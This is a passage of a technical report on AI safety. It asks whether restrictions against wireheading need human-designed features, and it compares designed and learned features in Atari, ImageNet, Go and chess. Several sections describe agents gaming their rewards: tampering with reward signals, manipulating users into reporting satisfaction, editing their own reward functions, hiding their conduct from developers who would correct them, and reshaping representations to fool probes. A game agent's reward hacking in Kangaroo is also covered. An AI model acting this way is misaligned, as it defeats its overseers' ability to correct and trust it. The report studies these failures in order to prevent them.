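The restraining bolt in Breakout worked because someone had written code to detect which bricks were left. Many of the other restrictions also depend on a person picking out something in the world, such as a camera, a vase or a grader, and describing it to a machine. The standard objection is that people can't keep doing this as systems become more capable. Written out as premises, it runs:

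1. A designer has to state a safety restriction in features that people understand.
2. Capable systems learn their own features instead of using ones that people designed.
3. Forcing human features on such a system makes it perform worse.
4. Developers won't accept worse performance for the sake of safety.

The conclusion is that developers won't restrict what their most capable systems represent. The argument depends on all four premises, and some have much better evidence than others.

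### Whether people have to understand the features

Some designs need features that people understand. Hibbard's agent can't pursue John Smith's health until someone finds the variable that represents it, and Holtman's planner can't ignore the stop button until someone finds the button in the world model.

Other designs don't require anyone to hand-design the agent's features. BoMAI's prior penalizes a world model for using memory, whatever the memory contains. Consequence invariance restricts what enters the training process but doesn't restrict the predictor's features. In SafeLife, the penalty reduced side effects using a single number from an autoencoder, which nobody interpreted. The restraining bolt needs readable features of its own, but the agent can keep whatever features it has learned. Concept erasure is an intermediate case, because the developer needs labelled examples of the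 forbidden fact but doesn't need to know how the network stores it.

So the premise is false as a general claim, but these designs still require human judgment. BoMAI's designers have to decide where the room ends, and the bolt's designers have to build a reliable detector.

### Having people approve the representation

Paul Christiano proposed extending his idea of approval-direction so that people could choose an agent's features without writing them. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he describes an agent that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

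Such an agent might find an action that the overseer mistakenly rates highly. Christiano proposes making the agent's internal steps depend on approval too. To exploit a mistake, the agent would first have to do something like search for actions that the overseer misjudges, and the overseer would presumably rate that search badly. This would block wireheading at the planning stage, provided the overseer can follow the agent's thinking.

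The overseer's limits also limit the agent. A chess program of this kind plays the moves the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano suggests having the overseer judge smaller steps, such as which line of play to explore next. Billions of sensible small choices could together produce much better play than the overseer's.

Arbital's *Learning representations* applies the idea to features. Christiano's example is a neural network that writes captions for images. The network turns an image into an internal representation, then uses it to predict how well a sentence describes the scene. *End-to-end* training adjusts both parts together to improve the captions. An approval-directed version would ask people to judge the representations and train the network to produce ones they approve of.

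Christiano sees two big problems. One is that human feedback is very expensive. Suppose a person takes a minute to judge the representation of one image. A million judgments would take almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A second model could learn to predict the judgments from a smaller sample, but it would have features of its own that nobody had approved. (Christiano accepts that approval has to stop somewhere. A program moves data between registers because that is its next instruction, and checking for approval would itself involve moving data between registers.)

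The other problem is that the people giving feedback have to understand the representation and the reasons for it. If they can't, they are approving something else, such as the quality of the captions.

Christiano considers approval especially important for state that persists, such as a memory that the agent writes at one step and reads at a later one. He prefers to judge the memory by immediate approval, as with actions, rather than train it on whatever earns approval later. This is partly because other tasks have the same structure. Someone designing a factory, for example, makes a preliminary design that later steps analyse and modify.

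In the loan experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, the rewritten application was persistent state. MONA stopped the model from hiding the applicant's nationality in it by giving the rewriting step no credit for the later decision. But the application was in ordinary English, which is about the easiest kind of state for an overseer to judge.

Hand-designed features are a special case of Christiano's proposal in which people choose the representation before training. He calls them unfashionable but not completely impractical, and imagines feature engineers working alongside automated searches. Unsupervised learning, which finds features without labelled answers, can also fit the proposal if its scoring rule favours representations that people would approve of. Both approaches use a simple stand-in for human approval, which avoids the expense of collecting feedback. Many systems already use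 unsupervised learning to find features before end-to-end training, so one could test how much of the end-to-end training is necessary. Christiano leaves open whether good performance depends on it.

Christiano thought recurrent networks were harder, because their internal state can also help encode the policy. Suppose one number in a cleaning robot's memory is 0.7 whenever the robot has seen a mess behind the sofa and is about to turn left. A person can't judge whether 0.7 is a good description of the room, because its meaning depends on how the rest of the network uses it. Christiano wrote that end-to-end training seemed especially essential for these networks, and that researchers would need significant progress even to start doing without it.

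### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, did much to make the claim that hand-designed features reduce performance influential. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that exploit human knowledge by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Researchers tend to work as if the amount were fixed, which would make adding their own knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system.

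He gives four examples:

- In chess, deep search on special hardware defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game.
- Go followed the same course 20 years later, with the addition of learning from self-play.
- In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.
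- In vision, researchers once searched images for edges, cylinders and hand-designed descriptions of small patches. Neural networks replaced all of these.

In each case, he argues, built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers who added it. Later it stopped helping and even held back progress, and the breakthrough came from search and learning.

Cheaper computation alone doesn't explain this pattern. Suppose built-in knowledge is worth an eightfold increase in computation, and the price of computation halves every two years. A general method then needs six years to catch up with today's knowledge-based system. But if the knowledge-based system also gets eight times the computation, it should still be ahead by the same factor. Sutton therefore also needs the claim that human knowledge complicates a method and makes it worse at using extra computation. He says the two approaches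 need not conflict but tend to in practice, partly because researchers become committed to one of them.

Sutton's examples are about knowledge that researchers added to improve performance. Researchers would hide the grader from a cleaning robot to prevent wireheading, not to make it clean better, so the examples don't show that hiding the grader would fail. They suggest that it may reduce performance, but the loss could be small if the restriction affects only a small part of what the agent represents.

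Sutton also says in the essay that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that designers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. This is a bigger problem for restricting an agent's state representation because, if he is right, any list of features that describe a reward channel will probably be incomplete.

### Where the human work goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay six days later. *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019) argues that learning moves human design elsewhere rather than removing it. Convolutional networks, a standard kind of image classifier, recognise an object anywhere in a picture because people designed the front end to handle changes in position. Brooks says training would cost many times more if the network had to learn this from scratch. People also choose the network's architecture, the training method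 and the labels.

Brooks adds that some networks make mistakes because their designers left something out. One network classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake because they know stop signs are red, and they see a surface as the same colour under different lighting. In his view, collecting enough images to teach a network the same thing would be another way of building in knowledge.

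He also objected to the resources that large networks require. They need far more examples than people do, only very large companies can afford to train them, and chips were improving more slowly than before. He wanted comparisons to count everything a solution uses, including power and human ingenuity. His claim that this use of resources was unsustainable looks weaker now than his other objections, since companies went on to train much larger networks.

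A commenter on his post thought that both men were right, and that the trick was to encode knowledge so that it rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, but found it far from obvious how to do this. A restriction against wireheading has to meet the same requirement.

Some of Sutton's later remarks support Brooks on human design. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that when networks generalise well, it is because researchers tried different representations until they found one that did. In his view, gradient descent solves the problems in the training data, but nothing in it favours solutions that also work elsewhere. He wants algorithms to find representations that generalise, so he doesn't see the human contribution as a good thing. But that contribution means people already influence the features of large networks, though much less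 directly than by writing them.

He also told Patel that the lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and needn't apply to the next 70 years. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he said there was nothing wrong with prior knowledge in principle. He called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they made enormous scaling possible but rely on a finite supply of human text.

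### Agents that build their own features

Sutton's recent proposals would make restrictions on features harder to maintain. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect agents to learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. They give the example of AlphaProof, a program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

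Silver and Sutton argue that human judgment limits an agent's performance when people rate actions without seeing the results, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Christiano accepted the same limit for approval-directed agents. Silver and Sutton also think human concepts can be a handicap. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. They expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking that don't use human language, and admit that this may make the agents harder to interpret.

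Sutton's own design is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". Its agent invents a feature, sets itself the problem of bringing that feature about, learns a way of acting that does so (an *option*), and learns to predict what the option leads to. These predictions make up its world model. Every component keeps learning, according to the abstract of his 2025 talk, *The Oak Architecture*. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he said at MIT that he wanted to build in nothing specific to the world. He also said he couldn't show large-scale examples, mainly because the field doesn't yet have reliable continual learning.

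If such an agent worked, a designer couldn't inspect its features once and then release it, because the agent might form a concept of its reward channel a year later. Everitt and colleagues warn that a belief-based reward function can misinterpret a model after retraining, and with this agent that risk would be constant.

#### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton propose to keep these agents under control through the reward. A neural network would compute the reward by combining signals from the world according to what the user wants. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the combination. If an agent made too many paperclips, people would show signs of concern, and the reward would change before the paperclips used up the Earth's resources.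 They say this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that the agent could get more reward by interfering with each of these signals. It could attach a step-counting wearable to a paint shaker, bribe an examiner for a good Spanish exam result, or force or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes argues that letting the system choose how to weight 100 different signals does not help if every possible combination rewards dangerous behaviour.

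In this report's terms, the paint shaker is input tampering and the forced feedback is reward function tampering. Silver and Sutton's plan assumes that the user will keep giving honest feedback while everything else adapts, but a capable agent would gain more from controlling that feedback than from controlling any other part of the reward channel.

Byrnes is less convincing about how likely this is. He considers it the default for powerful agents of this type, but not for today's language models, which he thinks inherit most of their behaviour from human text. He also points out that a planning agent usually judges its plans with a learned estimate of value instead of the reward itself. Many people avoid an addictive drug they would find rewarding because they don't want to become addicted, and an agent might refuse to wirehead for a similar reason. But it might instead edit its reward function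 to match its present values, as some people take medication that blocks the effect of a drug. Its designers could then no longer predict its goals from the reward they had written.

### Whether developers will pay

The final premise of the argument is about companies. A developer that cares only about its own costs will adopt a restriction if

$$p\,L > c,$$

where $c$ is the yearly cost of the restriction, $p$ is how much it reduces the yearly chance of a serious failure, and $L$ is the part of the damage that the developer would have to pay for. Suppose the restriction costs \$2 million and reduces the chance of a \$1 billion failure by one percentage point. If the developer would pay for only \$100 million of the damage, the restriction saves it \$1 million on average, and it will decline. For everyone together, the restriction saves \$10 million. Whether developers will pay therefore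 depends on liability and regulation as well as on performance.

The strength of the argument also depends on the restriction, because some have much greater drawbacks than others. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data with less than 1% extra computation and saw no loss in unrelated abilities. MONA would probably have kept AlphaGo from learning its most famous move. Byrnes notes that Silver and Sutton want agents to find effective strategies that people don't understand, while the MONA researchers consider such strategies dangerous. He thinks MONA limits an agent too much, but agrees that these strategies make agents more capable and less safe.

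Developers already pay to fix failures that they can see. After a failure like the one in the boat race, they change the reward and retrain the agent, which gives them a better product. Byrnes expects this cycle to keep working and making money until an agent can foresee that its developers will correct it and can hide what it is doing. At that stage, developers might leave the agent unrestricted because they don't know that they need a restriction, rather than because they refuse to pay for one.

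### Better, unreadable or impossible to constrain

People who say that hand-designed features don't scale may mean that learned features perform better, that people can't interpret learned features, or that people can't constrain them. Different experiments would settle each claim.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features perform better | They win on the same task with the same data and computation | Designed features do as well, or fixing only the safety-relevant ones costs little |
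| People cannot read learned features | Attempts to locate a concept fail in new situations | The concept turns up where expected, and altering it changes behaviour as predicted |
| People cannot constrain learned features | The forbidden knowledge or behaviour returns whatever designers try | A constraint survives further training and deliberate attack |

The performance claim is the easiest to test, and it has been tested many times in contests in games, vision and other fields. Even if learned features clearly perform better, that wouldn't establish either of the other claims. A network can outperform hand-written code and still represent the camera in a part of the network that people can locate.

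Researchers can also constrain a feature without reading it, or read one without being able to constrain it. The SafeLife penalty constrained an agent through a feature that nobody had read. Elazar and Goldberg could read the race of a tweet's author from the network's activations but couldn't completely remove that information.

### Finding concepts after training

If people can read learned features, a designer can restrict an agent's state representation without designing the features by hand. The network can learn whatever features work best, and the designer can look for the relevant ones afterwards. *Interpretability* research, which tries to work out what a network's activations represent, could therefore replace much of the design work.

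Suppose a cleaning robot's network has two activations. The first averages 2 whether the camera is clear or covered by a cloth, while the second averages 1 when it is clear and 5 when it is covered. The second activation is a candidate for "the camera is covered", with a threshold at 3. The designer should next test it on cases that weren't used to find it. If it also rises to 5 in a dark room, it probably represents darkness. If it stays at 1 when someone turns the camera to the wall, it may represent cloth. Finally, the designer can set it to 5 while the camera is clear and see whether the robot behaves as if it couldn't see. Without this last test, the designer knows that the network contains the information but not whether the robot uses it.

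The concept-erasure experiments partly test whether researchers can locate human concepts, with fairly encouraging results. Linear probes often detect attributes such as gender, and more capable language models separated such information more cleanly in Akbari and colleagues' tests. This is evidence against the idea that features always become harder to read as systems improve, though the experiments covered only a few attributes that people had already labelled.

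A reward channel is harder to probe for. A clean floor and a clean image nearly always occur together, like the collapsed lungs and chest tubes in He and colleagues' X-rays, so a probe for one may detect the other instead. A probe, like an adversary, also can't test for a fact that never varies. Finally, a designer has to think of a concept before looking for it, so if agents develop the non-human ways of thinking that Silver and Sutton hope for, they could have important concepts that nobody looks for.

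Reading features with probes also becomes less reliable once training depends on the readings. Byrnes suspects that the human brain's reward system works partly by probing a person's plans and thoughts, so that planning something cruel can feel bad before the person does it. A designer could similarly penalise a robot when a probe detects a plan to cover the lens. But training would then favour any change that lowers the probe's reading, including a change in how the network represents the plan. Elazar and Goldberg's encoder defeated its adversary in this way. A designer who keeps some probes out of training has a better chance of noticing such a change, as long as nobody uses those probes' readings to choose which version of the robot to keep.

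## Designed and learned features in Atari games

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, provide the closest thing to a controlled test of whether learned features outperform designed ones. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that lets a program play these games. The program receives the screen, which is 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, and picks one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in the score. Every agent faces the same games, which outside companies made to entertain people, so researchers couldn't tailor them to a favourite method.

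### Hand-designed features

Bellemare and colleagues used a *linear* learner, which estimates the value of each action $a$ in state $s$ as a weighted sum of features:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_{a,i}\,\phi_i(s).$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ but can't create new features $\phi$, so the results depend heavily on what the designers supply. They tried five sets:

- *Basic* divides the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and records which of the 128 colours appear in each tile, for a total of 28,672 yes-or-no features.
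- *BASS* uses only eight colours but adds pairs, such as red in one tile and blue in another.
- *DISCO* tries to detect objects, sort them into classes and track their positions and velocities.
- *LSH* uses random projections that tend to give similar screens the same features.
- *RAM* ignores the screen and reads the console's 1,024 bits of memory, along with every pair of bits.

In 40 of 55 games, the learners did better than trivial policies such as always pressing the same button. BASS generally did best. DISCO is closest to how a person would describe a game, but it did reasonably well on the five games the researchers used for tuning and much worse on the others. RAM contains the full state of the console's memory, yet it did no better than the screen-based features, because the memory bits didn't present the information in a form a linear learner could use.

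### Learning from pixels

A year later, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the designed features with a neural network. Their *deep Q-network*, or DQN, takes as input the last four frames, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Two layers of small filters slide across the frames to detect patterns. A layer of 256 artificial neurons combines the filters' outputs, and the network outputs an estimated value for each action.

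Training moves each estimate towards the reward the agent received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

In a technique called *experience replay*, the agent stores its recent experience and learns from random samples of it, so that long runs of nearly identical frames don't dominate training. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes this technique as critical to DQN's success, because performance deteriorated severely without it.

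DQN beat the earlier linear learners in all seven games that Mnih's team tried. In Breakout it averaged 168 points, compared with 6 for the best linear learner and 31 for an expert human. In Pong it averaged 20, compared with −17 for the best linear learner and −3 for the human. In Seaquest it scored 1,705, far below the human's 28,010.

Designed features led to a higher best score than DQN's in one of the seven games, Space Invaders. An earlier program that evolved its networks, and received the locations and types of objects from a hand-written detector, scored 1,720 in its best game, compared with 1,075 for DQN. DQN's best scores were higher in the other six games. DQN also needed one manual adjustment for Space Invaders. It normally chose an action on every fourth frame, but the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible to the agent, so the researchers switched to every third frame.

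In 2015, DeepMind trained a version of DQN on 49 games, for 200 million frames each. It reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. These percentages set random play at 0% and the tester at 100%:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

In Breakout, DQN scored 401.2, the tester 31.8 and random play 1.7. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, DQN reached 1,327%. DQN scored 0% in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must explore for a long time before it earns any reward.

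DQN's advantage over the linear learners didn't come only from its features. It also had far more training, and its network could combine features in ways the linear learners couldn't. The comparison is therefore a less clear case of what Sutton called the bitter lesson than it looks.

### Writing down what the network assumes

Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate these causes. They pointed out that DQN's designers had built three assumptions into it before training. Its filters slide across the screen, so the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Its input contains several frames, so it can detect movement. Its filters are also small, which suits the small clusters of pixels that make up objects in early video games. The researchers encoded each assumption as a set of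 fixed features and gave these to a linear learner.

They began with relative positions. One of their features is true if there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, anywhere on the screen. BASS would need a separate feature for each place where this could happen. On a 16 by 14 grid, for example, one tile can be directly below another in 208 places, and what a learner finds out about the pattern in one place doesn't carry over to the other 207. With relative positions, the learner has to learn only one weight.

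This change alone raised the average score in Pong from −19.2 to 4.9. The new features did better than Basic, BASS, DISCO and LSH in 41 of 53 games. The comparison is fairly clean because the old and new features were both used with linear learners trained for 5,000 games.

Next they added movement by comparing the colours on the current screen with those from five frames earlier. Finally, they grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into "blobs" and recorded the positions of the blobs instead of the pixels. They called the result Blob-PROST. The table gives scores after 200 million frames of training. The linear scores are averages over 24 runs, while the DQN scores come from a single run.

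| Game | Relative positions | With movement | With blobs | DQN (2015) | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 9.3 |
| Breakout | 7.1 | 15.0 | 46.7 | 401.2 | 31.8 |
| Q*bert | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 | 10,596 | 13,455 |
| Frostbite | 1,975 | 2,383 | 3,390 | 328 | 4,335 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 300 | 346 | 778 | 0 | 4,367 |
| Star Gunner | 1,355 | 1,020 | 1,228 | 57,997 | 10,250 |

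Blob-PROST's median run beat DQN in 21 of the 49 games, and its best run beat DQN in 32. Both comparisons are somewhat unfair. The best of 24 runs has an advantage over a single run, but DQN's reported score came from its best-performing saved network, and its training also used information about when the player lost a life. Liang and colleagues concluded that Blob-PROST was competitive but probably slightly worse overall. On an ordinary processor, Blob-PROST was also much faster, making 56 to 300 decisions per second depending on the game, while DQN made about five.

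So a good part of DQN's gain came from structural assumptions that a person can write down. This supports Brooks's point that people design much of what a convolutional network appears to learn. But the researchers knew which assumptions to write down because they had studied a network that already worked. And DQN still did far better in shooting games such as Star Gunner and in games such as Breakout, where the player benefits from a view of the whole screen.

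Hand-designed features aren't always easy to inspect, which also matters for safety. Blob-PROST has about 115 million possible features, too many to review one by one, though most never occur. They are still easier to restrict than DQN's filters. Each pairwise feature involves two colours, so if an object has a colour of its own, a designer can delete every feature with that colour using a single rule.

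### What later agents achieved

Agents that learn from pixels kept improving. In 2020, Agent57 outperformed the human benchmark on the standard set of 57 games, which showed that designers didn't need to write features for each game to reach this level. Its success can't be credited to learned features alone, because it also used a "meta-controller" for learning in the different games, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

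Researchers still use the Atari benchmark, but to study different questions. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) focuses on ten games where progress has been unusually slow, and trains an agent that learns from a single stream of play. *JAXtari* (2026) provides a fast version of the games that researchers can easily modify. *AtariBench* (2026) tests general-purpose models that handle both images and text. In 30-second runs of 16 games, agents trained for a single game ranked first in 14. Specialised agents that learn from pixels therefore still outperform general models on this benchmark, at least over short stretches of play.

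### A Pong agent that watched the wrong paddle

A high score doesn't reveal which features an agent relies on. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which have to make decisions through concepts people can read.

In a SCoBot, an object detector turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour. Hand-written functions then use this list to compute quantities such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. An action selector chooses a move using only this information. The selector starts as a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and an algorithm then converts it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons. In a skiing game, for instance, one branch moves the skier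 right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When the researchers read the tree for a SCoBot that played Pong well, they found that the agent compared the height of its own paddle with its opponent's and largely ignored the ball.

This happened because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 recorded frames of random play, the researchers found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

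To check this, they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The SCoBot's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the score of an ordinary deep network trained on pixels, which had apparently learned a similar shortcut. Nobody had noticed this shortcut in earlier deep agents, partly because a common diagnostic tool was misleading. *Importance maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision, had marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a sensible player.

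To fix this, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. They also removed concepts they considered irrelevant to Pong, such as colour and orientation.

| Agent | Score in normal Pong | With the opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, trained on pixels | 16.4 | Random level |
| SCoBot with all objects | 17.2 | Random level |
| SCoBot with the opponent removed | 17.5 | Can still play |

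Random play scores −20.7 and the human reference score is 14.6. The difference between 17.2 and 17.5 is well within the variation between runs, so hiding the opponent had no clear effect on the agent's score in normal play, but it did make the agent rely on the ball. An agent that can't see its opponent can still win by returning the ball at steep angles that are hard to reach.

The object list made this restriction unusually precise because the detector had already listed the ball and the paddle as separate objects. If Delfosse's team had instead erased every linear trace of the opponent's height from a learned representation, they would also have removed about 99% of the variation in the ball's height, because the two heights had a correlation of 99.6%. The chest X-rays of He and colleagues presented the same difficulty.

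#### Why this wasn't wireheading

The Pong agent learned a misleading shortcut, but it didn't interfere with its reward. It did return the ball, and the score counter worked properly. The shortcut caused trouble only when the game changed.

This fault was easier to fix than wireheading would be, because the ball contained the same information as the opponent's paddle, so the agent lost no reward when it could no longer use the paddle. Tampering usually yields more reward than the task, and an agent can learn it as a habit even without a feature for the reward channel.

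The other games in the study show that readable features don't prevent reward hacking either. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but she can earn more points by punching monkeys. Both the deep agents and the SCoBots without human guidance tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch them. Removing concepts wasn't enough here, so the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey. The guided agent then completed the level.

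An extra reward can create new problems. In the skiing game, the researchers first rewarded the agent for being close to the next pair of flags, and it learned to stop between them, so they added a reward for speed. The concepts made both the flawed reward and its correction easy to write, but someone still had to watch the agent play to notice the problem.

#### What the method needs

The first requirement is a good object detector. The researchers used OCAtari, a tool that reads object positions almost perfectly from the console's memory. When they simulated a worse detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the others by a few pixels, object-based neural agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But a list of objects isn't enough for some games, such as Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent also has to represent a maze.

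The method also needs a person who knows which features matter. That person had to recognise the problem with the opponent's paddle when reading the tree, though they didn't have to suspect it in advance. This is fairly easy in Pong, where a player should obviously watch the ball, but it would be much harder in a task where nobody knows what a good decision should depend on.

Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots did at least as well as deep agents in all nine games they tried. However, training was short, at 20 million frames, and the deep agents were weaker than usual. In Kangaroo, the deep agent scored 790 in the version of the benchmark used for the comparison, but 13,297 in an older version with different settings. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) had already warned in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that researchers evaluate agents on these games in very different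 ways. The result is good evidence that readable features need not reduce performance much in simple games with limited training, but it is weak evidence about anything larger.

### Masking the input

The Pong shortcut is probably typical of deep agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made simpler versions of Atari games and tested agents trained on the originals. The changes don't trouble people, but the agents' scores fell sharply across several algorithms and network designs.

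One response is to give a network less visual information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) does this by using object detection to mask the screen. In the simplest version, a binary mask keeps the locations of objects but not their appearance. In the game Amidar, a network with ordinary DQN-style input scored 565, but only 150 after the researchers changed what the player's character looked like. With binary masks, the network scored 520 in the original game and 541 after the change.

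The choice of mask matters, however. Another version, which puts each kind of object on a separate layer, handled the change to the player well. But when the enemies' appearance changed instead, its score fell from 526 to 108, while the ordinary network's score hardly changed. None of the masks solved the problem of changes to the game's rules.

Agents can also learn what to mask. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, worked with simulated robots instead of Atari games. Their agents receive a list of separate variables, such as joint angles and speeds. The researchers multiply each variable $x_i$ by a learned weight between 0 and 1:

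$$\tilde{x}_i = \sigma(\theta_i)\, x_i, \qquad \sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

Every $\theta_i$ starts at 0, so every variable starts at half strength. Ordinary reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights along with the rest of the network. The same mask applies in every state, so a variable that the agent learns to ignore stays suppressed throughout the task.

The researchers tested the mask on 12 control tasks with 40 useless variables added to the input. Half of these were random noise, and the other half depended on the agent's actions but had no effect on the task. The extra variables made three standard algorithms learn much more slowly. With the mask, the agent performed almost as well as one that received only the relevant variables. It did not need to be told which variables were relevant, but the researchers had to choose which part of the agent would train the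 mask. When they let its policy and its value estimates adjust the same mask, the agent earned almost no reward.

This is an easy way to remove distractions, but it gives little protection against wireheading. The mask is soft, so a variable at $\theta_i = -4$ still gets through at about 1.8% of its strength, and the next layer can restore it by multiplying by 56. More importantly, training keeps whatever helps the agent earn reward. That would probably include the opponent's paddle in Pong and, for a cleaning robot that can cover its own camera, a variable for the location of a cloth.

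## Designed and learned features in vision, board games, tables and language agents

The deep Q-network's advantage on Atari came partly from longer training and a more flexible network. Similar confounds affect the best-known successes of learned features in image recognition and Go. Chess allows a cleaner comparison because programmers replaced one part of a program and kept the rest unchanged.

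### Images

In the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on the same 1.2 million labelled images. The usual measure was *top-5 error*, the share of photographs whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error as 28.2% in 2010, when entrants used older kinds of features, and 16.4% in 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won.

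AlexNet took the pixels' red, green and blue values as input and had 60 million adjustable parameters, according to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The runner-up, the ISI team, used *Fisher vectors*, which summarise how the small patches in one image differ from the patches in a large collection of images. People designed the formula for these vectors, and a linear classifier learned how to weigh the results. ISI's error was about 26%. The error with designed features had therefore fallen by about two percentage points in two years, and AlexNet's error was about ten points lower than ISI's.

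As on Atari, the designed features were paired with a linear method, so the ten-point gap doesn't measure the value of learned features alone. But the winning networks' error kept falling, to 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained person, and to 2.25% in 2017. The organisers then retired the classification contest.

### Go

AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, took the board as 48 grids, each 19 by 19. Most of them follow directly from the rules of Go (Silver, 2016). They record the colour of each stone, how long ago a player placed it, which moves are legal, and how many *liberties* each group of stones has. A liberty is an empty point next to the group, and a group with none left comes off the board. The designers also added one tactical feature, the outcome of a *ladder*. A ladder is a chase that can run across the whole board before one side captures the other's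 stones.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used only 17 grids. Eight show the current player's stones now and at the seven previous time steps, eight show the opponent's, and the last shows whose turn it is. It learned entirely from games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

The score is less informative about features than it looks, because almost everything else had changed too. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, measured the effect of two changes to the network in Elo points, a scale of playing strength. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, its expected share of the points is

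$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

or about 75% for a gap of 200. A newer type of network added more than 600 points. Merging two networks, one for choosing moves and one for judging positions, added around 600 more.

A third program, AlphaGo Master, is a better comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but kept the designed features.

| Program | Input | Started from human games? | Elo |
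|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Designed features | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | The same designed features | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | Stones, recent history and whose turn it is | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, but AlphaGo Master had already gained 1,119 of those points while keeping its designed features. Removing the features can therefore explain at most the remaining 327 points, and AlphaGo Master also differed from AlphaGo Zero by learning from human games and using fast random playouts to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit the new algorithm with most of the improvement.

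KataGo, a later program that also learned from self-play, brought designed features back to Go. Its inputs included liberties, ladders and areas where a group can never be captured. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that without these inputs and two small rules about passing, the program was 161 Elo points weaker after the same amount of computation, and it needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach a given strength. The ladder inputs probably helped because ladders are hard to discover. AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training, although human beginners learn them early.

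KataGo's network was also trained to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, not only who would win. If the program lost because it misjudged one corner, comparing its predictions with the final ownership identified that corner. Leaving out the ownership predictions and similar ones of the final score slowed training by a factor of 1.65, slightly more than leaving out the designed inputs did. These test runs lasted only about two days, so they show that design saved computation, but not that it would make a fully trained program stronger.

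### Chess

Stockfish, a free chess program, searches through possible moves and scores each resulting position. Until 2020, it calculated this score with a formula that experts had written using chess concepts and tuned through test games. That August, the developers added a small neural network that could calculate the score instead. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast games between the two versions. The version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of about 93 Elo points. In games with more computing power, its lead was about 89 points.

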